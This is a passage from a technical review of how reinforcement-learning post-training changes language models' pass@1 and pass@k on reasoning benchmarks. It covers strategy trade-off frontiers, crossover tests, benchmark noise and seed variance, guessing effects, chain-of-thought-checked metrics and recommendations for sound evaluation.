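Outside such controlled settings, the question is hard to settle. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a new behaviour appears after RL, it is usually unclear whether the base model lacked it, rarely used it, or had examples of it in its original training data.

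Training can also damage a model's ability to carry out a strategy. If training changed only how often the model used each strategy, a model that had abandoned one could still complete a solution once someone started it. Zhou and Li's Countdown models could often do this. Yang gave ProRL the beginning of a correct base-model solution to each of nine competition problems that ProRL had stopped solving. ProRL finished correctly in 2.3% of attempts when given the first 2,048 tokens, and in 17.2% when given 4,096, which was nearly the whole solution. In one case it worked out the step needed for the right answer, then abandoned it and returned to a common wrong answer. Nine problems are a small sample, but on these the model seems to have lost the ability to follow the solution through, as well as the habit of starting it.

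### The frontier between the two measures

Even where a trade-off exists, some mixes are better than others. For each floor γ between 0 and 1, Liu describes the best mix as the one that maximizes pass@1 while keeping every problem's success probability at or above γ times its starting value. As γ falls from 1 to 0, these mixes trace a frontier.

In the two-strategy example that starts with A at 60%, the best pass@1 with a floor of γ is 0.56 − 0.128γ. A floor of 1 allows no gain. With a floor of one half, A's share can rise to 80% and pass@1 to 49.6%. With no floor, the model uses only A and pass@1 is 56%.

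A run that wastes some of its attempts lies inside the frontier and can improve both pass@1 and coverage. For example, the model may sometimes use a strategy that never solves anything, such as rambling until it runs out of space.

| Model | A, B, useless | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48%, 32%, 20% | 34.6% | 95.7% |
| Ordinary run | 90%, 5%, 5% | 51.6% | 78.4% |
| Run with a diversity method | 90%, 10%, 0% | 52.8% | 84.6% |
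| Starting mix without the useless attempts | 60%, 40%, 0% | 43.2% | 98.3% |

The diversity method beats the ordinary run on both pass@1 and coverage but still has less coverage than the starting model. Liu uses this difference in baseline to reconcile the theorem with methods that raise pass@1 and pass@k together. The theorem compares a trained model with its starting model, while most of those methods' gains are over a standard RLVR run.

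The last row beats the starting model on both measures. This is also consistent with the theorem, because no problem is solved only by the useless strategy, so exclusive specialisation doesn't hold. Real base models can waste many of their attempts. In Yang's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish its answer in 78% of attempts, and two RL-trained versions stayed well ahead of it at every k up to 128.

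The frontier is less useful for predicting whether a particular method will work. Liu places ordinary GRPO at the no-floor end of the frontier in one part of the paper and inside the frontier in another. At the no-floor end, pass@1 is already as high as it can be, so no diversity method could raise it. Researchers who haven't measured each strategy's success on each problem can tell that a run was inside the frontier only if another method beat it on both pass@1 and coverage.

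### What measured curves show

Liu trained no models and used published averages from *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, GRPO led its base model by 14.9 points at k = 1 and 3.0 points at k = 64, but trailed by 0.8 points at k = 256, where its three runs were between 0.2 and 1.5 points behind. On MATH500, the base model did not overtake GRPO within 256 attempts.

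A single crossover fits Liu's theory, but it also fits most other explanations of diversity collapse, and curves averaged over many problems can't test a theorem about individual ones. In the same data, GRPO+PBA, which holds the model close to the base model on problems where the base model rarely succeeds, had higher pass@k than both GRPO and the base model at every k measured. Liu suggests that the crossover for GRPO+PBA comes after 256 attempts, which the data can't confirm.

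Yang tests for a crossover more strictly, by comparing the two models on the same problems and putting a confidence band around the difference in pass@k. The band has to cover the whole curve at once, because estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts and their errors tend to be correlated. Yang constructs the band by repeatedly reweighting the problems at random, giving each problem the same weight at every k. A crossover counts as established only if the band is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at some larger k.

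Yang applied this to four models on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts at each and a generous limit on answer length.

| Trained model | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 128 | Problems gained | Problems lost | Crossover established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | 12 | 33 | Yes, between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | 11 | 33 | Yes, between k = 12 and 63 |
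| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | 22 | 14 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | 21 | 22 | No |

AceReason lost 14 problems without a fall in pass@k, although some of these losses are probably due to chance. In the two smaller models, the most common wrong answer to a lost problem accounted for more than half the attempts, compared with 32% on comparable problems that the models could still solve.

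Agents that act over several turns also seem to avoid the crossover. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, with three RL algorithms and on tasks that included programming and a grid-navigation game. This doesn't refute Liu, since a crossover could still appear with more attempts than were tested.

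Yang's controlled runs went much further, to 4,096 attempts. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and used 3,000 new problems. Four GRPO runs fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were 10 to 17 problems behind at 4,096. Only one of these crossovers met the strict test, and the deficits at 4,096 were within the margin of error.

A fifth run used supervised fine-tuning on 1,405 problems with reference solutions. It raised pass@1 by about 12 points, roughly half as much as GRPO did, and its pass@k was higher than the base model's at every k. At 4,096 attempts it solved 24 more problems than the base model, a statistically significant difference. Fine-tuning gives the model solutions from outside, so the model isn't limited to Liu's fixed set of strategies. All five runs lasted only 100 to 132 updates, and longer fine-tuning has reduced coverage in other experiments.

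## How reliable are the measurements?

Many reported changes in pass@k are too small to trust because they depend on a few problems or a single training run. At large k, lucky guesses can also determine which of two models scores higher. Pass@1 is usually easier to measure, since every attempt at every problem adds information.

### A few problems can decide the result

On a 30-problem test such as one year's AIME, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points of coverage. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, traced two changes in coverage back to individual problems. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, and drew 1,024 answers to each test problem from the model before and after training. Coverage fell from 27 problems to 25 on AIME 2024 and rose from 23 to 25 on AIME 2025. Only four problems changed status:

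| Test | Problem | Correct answers before training | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Placing chips on a grid | 3 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | Colouring an octagon | 1 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | Area of a region | 0 | 24 |
| AIME 2025 | Remainder from a recurrence | 0 | 1 |

Only the change on the area problem is clearly real. If training had no effect on the chip problem, there would still be a 1 in 4 chance that all three correct answers came from the same model. Results are even less stable for a problem with a success probability of 1 in 1,024. Two tests of the same model, with 1,024 attempts each, would disagree nearly half the time about whether it can solve that problem.

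When two problems switch between solved and unsolved, chance alone would make both switch in the same direction half the time. For a drop to be significant at the usual 5% level, a model would have to lose six problems and gain none, a fall of 20 points on a 30-problem benchmark.

A larger test helps, but even several hundred problems can be too few to detect a small change in coverage. Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained a version of the model on mathematics and code together. On 377 programming problems from CodeContests, it gained 12 problems and lost 22. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. If 9% of problems change status, as they did here, a test needs roughly 1,750 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point change in coverage.

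A change in coverage is easier to establish when a model starts solving new problems without losing any, or the reverse. On BoxNet, a set of 100 planning problems about moving boxes to their targets, Gemma-3-12B-IT could solve 16 problems before mathematics training. After training, it could solve those 16 and 14 more. Its pass@1 still fell from 9.1% to 7.3% because it succeeded less often on the original 16.

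Drawing too few samples adds more noise. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) notes that the usual pass@k estimate varies most when k is close to the number of samples. With 1,024 samples and k = 1,024, a problem scores 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise, so a problem with one lucky answer scores the same as a problem with a thousand correct ones.

### Another training run can give another answer

In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) repeated each main training run with three random seeds. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 GSM8K problems, using either GRPO or rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). In RFT, the model makes eight attempts at each problem and is then trained on the shortest correct one. A second version of RFT added a KL penalty. They tested the models on 100 other GSM8K problems, with 32 attempts at each. The last two columns show how much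 the variety of the model's output changed during training.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 | Distinct answers per problem | Token-level entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 57.1% | 91.0% | 97.2% | +0.56 | +0.028 |
| RFT with penalty | 57.4% | 90.8% | 96.7% | +0.52 | +0.032 |
| GRPO | 63.4% | 91.4% | 96.9% | −1.30 | −0.055 |

GRPO reduced variety in all three runs, and both versions of RFT increased it in all three. GRPO also had clearly higher pass@1. On the same problems, in the two seeds with complete records, it led plain RFT by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 7.1). At 8 and 32 attempts, the differences were at most two points and every interval included zero.

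Rath and colleagues rightly conclude that pass@k can't show that training has preserved diversity, because pass@k depends only on how often attempts succeed. That isn't a fault in pass@k as a measure of coverage, though. The methods they compared may have had similar coverage. The experiment could also have missed real differences of two to three points, about the size of many pass@k gains reported for changes to RLVR.

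The number of runs needed to detect a gain depends on how much results vary between repeated runs. Verma calculates that detecting a two-point gain would take about 100 seeds per method and a five-point gain 16, which implies a standard deviation of about five points between runs. In Zhang and Zhang's experiments with GGPO, the standard deviation was below 0.2 points, so three runs were more than enough.

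The spread in scores between runs can differ widely even for a single method. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method in which one copy of a model writes questions from textbook excerpts and another copy learns to answer them. On the mathematics problems in OlympiadBench, the standard deviation across three runs was 0.3 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and 4.9 points for one with 8 billion. Researchers therefore have to measure the spread in their own experiment and can't rely on a figure from someone else's.

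### When guessing is enough

On a question with four options, random guessing finds the right answer within k attempts with probability 1 − 0.75^k. The table compares this with results from Cheng, Huang and colleagues for Qwen3-14B-Base and its mathematics-trained version on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Attempts (k) | Random guessing | Base model | Trained model |
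|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 36.7% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 69.1% | 70.7% |
| 16 | 99.0% | 91.1% | 84.5% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| 1,024 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% |

The base model overtakes the trained model somewhere between 4 and 16 attempts. But at 16 attempts random guessing beats both models, so the base model may be ahead only because its wrong answers are spread more evenly over the options.

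Chen, Lu and colleagues leave pure multiple-choice tests out of their pass@k comparison because a model can guess the right answer given enough attempts. INFUSER, trained from Qwen3-8B-Base, had higher pass@k than the base model at every k up to 128 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and HMMT, another mathematics competition. Guessing probably doesn't explain this lead, since random guesses would solve only about 12% of AIME problems in 128 attempts and would mostly help the model with more varied answers, which is usually the base model. On BBEH, a broad set of hard reasoning problems, the base model overtook INFUSER at k = 4. Chen, Lu and colleagues attribute this to INFUSER giving less varied answers on general reasoning.

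Questions without listed options can also have few possible answers. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them. It solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. They propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems on which a model's success probability is at least τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of it:

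pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

The weight on each threshold is the same expression that pass@k training applies to each problem. At k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. At k = 1,024, 95% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.3%.

On a harder version of the probability problems, the starting model was well ahead of its RLVR-trained versions at thresholds below 1%, but its score was much lower at a threshold of 2.5%. Guessing at random among 30 equally likely answers would succeed 3.3% of the time, so a lead at such low thresholds is poor evidence of reasoning. A higher threshold isn't always better, though. When a program can check every attempt and guesses almost never pass, as in formal proof, one correct attempt in 200 is enough to solve the problem.

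### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, which uses the standard estimator but counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), are right.

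Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, its RLVR-trained version, on five mathematics benchmarks. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters judged each solution several times. They then calculated the results under three rules, accepting the reasoning if any, most or all of the judgements were favourable.

Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The benefit of training was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model already solved most problems correctly within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. CoT-Pass@K therefore changes the conclusion for AIME, where guessing matters most at these values of k, but the evidence of lost coverage elsewhere remains.

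Yue and colleagues found mostly valid reasoning behind their base model's rare successes, but they looked at GSM8K, which is much easier than AIME.

The judge also makes mistakes, and more attempts give it more chances to make one. Suppose guessing gives the correct answer to an AIME problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge accepts a tenth of the flawed solutions that reach the correct answer. Guessing would then appear to solve about 10% of problems in 1,024 attempts, compared with 64% without the judge. The judge could also reject valid reasoning because it is brief or untidy, which might put the base model at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but a full check would have been impractical.

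Flawed reasoning inflates pass@1 as well. Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training and found that after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time. A substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning. They also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, provided it leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. That condition can fail on a problem with a reliable shortcut, and training would then reinforce the shortcut.

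### Why a diversity score can't replace pass@k

A set of attempts can become much more diverse without solving more problems, as in the GSM8K experiment in *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models*. The diversity score is the logarithm of the squared volume that the embeddings of ten solutions span. It was −20.0 for ordinary sampling, and −15.8 and −9.6 for two methods of selecting diverse solutions. The increase from −20.0 to −9.6 multiplies the typical squared volume by about 33,000, but pass@10 was one point lower with each method than with ordinary sampling.

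Diversity can also fall without a loss of coverage. Cheng, Huang and colleagues collected 16 attempts at each of 240 questions from Qwen3-14B-Base and 16 from its mathematics-trained version, then had a language model sort the solutions by method. Training reduced the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66, with the largest drops in programming. But on CodeContests, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 238 problems and the trained model solved 240.

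About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a method that was missing from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those methods may not be new to the base model, because 16 attempts can easily miss a rare method. If the base model used a method in 5% of its attempts, 16 attempts would miss it 44% of the time.

Accuracy can distort diversity scores too, because a model that is right more often usually gives fewer distinct answers. When Rath and colleagues compared only the wrong answers, most of the diversity gap between GRPO and RFT disappeared. Among correct solutions, the share of distinct three-word sequences was still about 15% lower for GRPO, but this is mainly a difference in wording.

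### What a convincing test would report

A claim that a method raises pass@k without lowering pass@1 needs comparison with both the base model and a standard RLVR run. Without the base model, training that made the model worse can look like an improvement. On 100 of the harder MATH-500 problems, Rath and colleagues found that GRPO had higher pass@1 than RFT, but both scored below the starting model at every k. RFT was 3 to 3.5 points below the starting model for up to four attempts. GRPO's deficit grew from 0.7 points at k = 1 to 3.7 at k = 16, though it stayed within the margin of error.

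The test should also report the whole curve, from one attempt to several hundred. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32 because more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer. But many of the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found occur at larger k. It is better to choose problems whose answers are hard to guess than to stop early, and to draw more samples than the largest k reported.

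Each method needs several training runs, with seeds chosen in advance. The confidence interval should be for the difference between two models on the same problems, because the same problems tend to be hard for both and separate intervals don't account for this. Yang's confidence bands show this difference for the whole curve. Resampling the problems captures only the uncertainty from the choice of problems, so the interval also has to include variation between training runs.

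Failing to find a significant drop in pass@1 doesn't show that there was no loss. Flat-RLVR's average pass@1 in mathematics was 0.4 points below GRPO's, which is compatible with no true loss but also with one larger than 0.4 points. Researchers should state in advance the largest loss they would accept, perhaps one point, and then show that the confidence interval excludes anything worse.

Sampling settings can also create or remove a measured difference between models. Zhang and colleagues measured pass@256 for one RL-trained model on 120 AIME problems and got 58.3%, 61.4% and 59.1% at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Qwen3-4B with an RL-trained version, Polaris-4B-Preview, on AIME 2025. Qwen3-4B never matched Polaris by making more attempts at a single temperature. When its attempts were spread over several temperatures,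 both models solved 27 of the 30 problems, but Polaris had used only one temperature. A fair comparison uses the same settings for both models, or tunes each model's settings on problems outside the test set and allows both the same number of attempts.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* comes close to this standard. It compares its method, PBA, with the base model and with a GRPO run that is identical except that it lacks PBA's added penalty. It uses three seeds chosen in advance and the same sampling settings throughout, and reports results from 1 to 256 attempts. But it draws only 256 samples per problem, so its pass@256 still depends on whether each model happened to solve a problem at least once.
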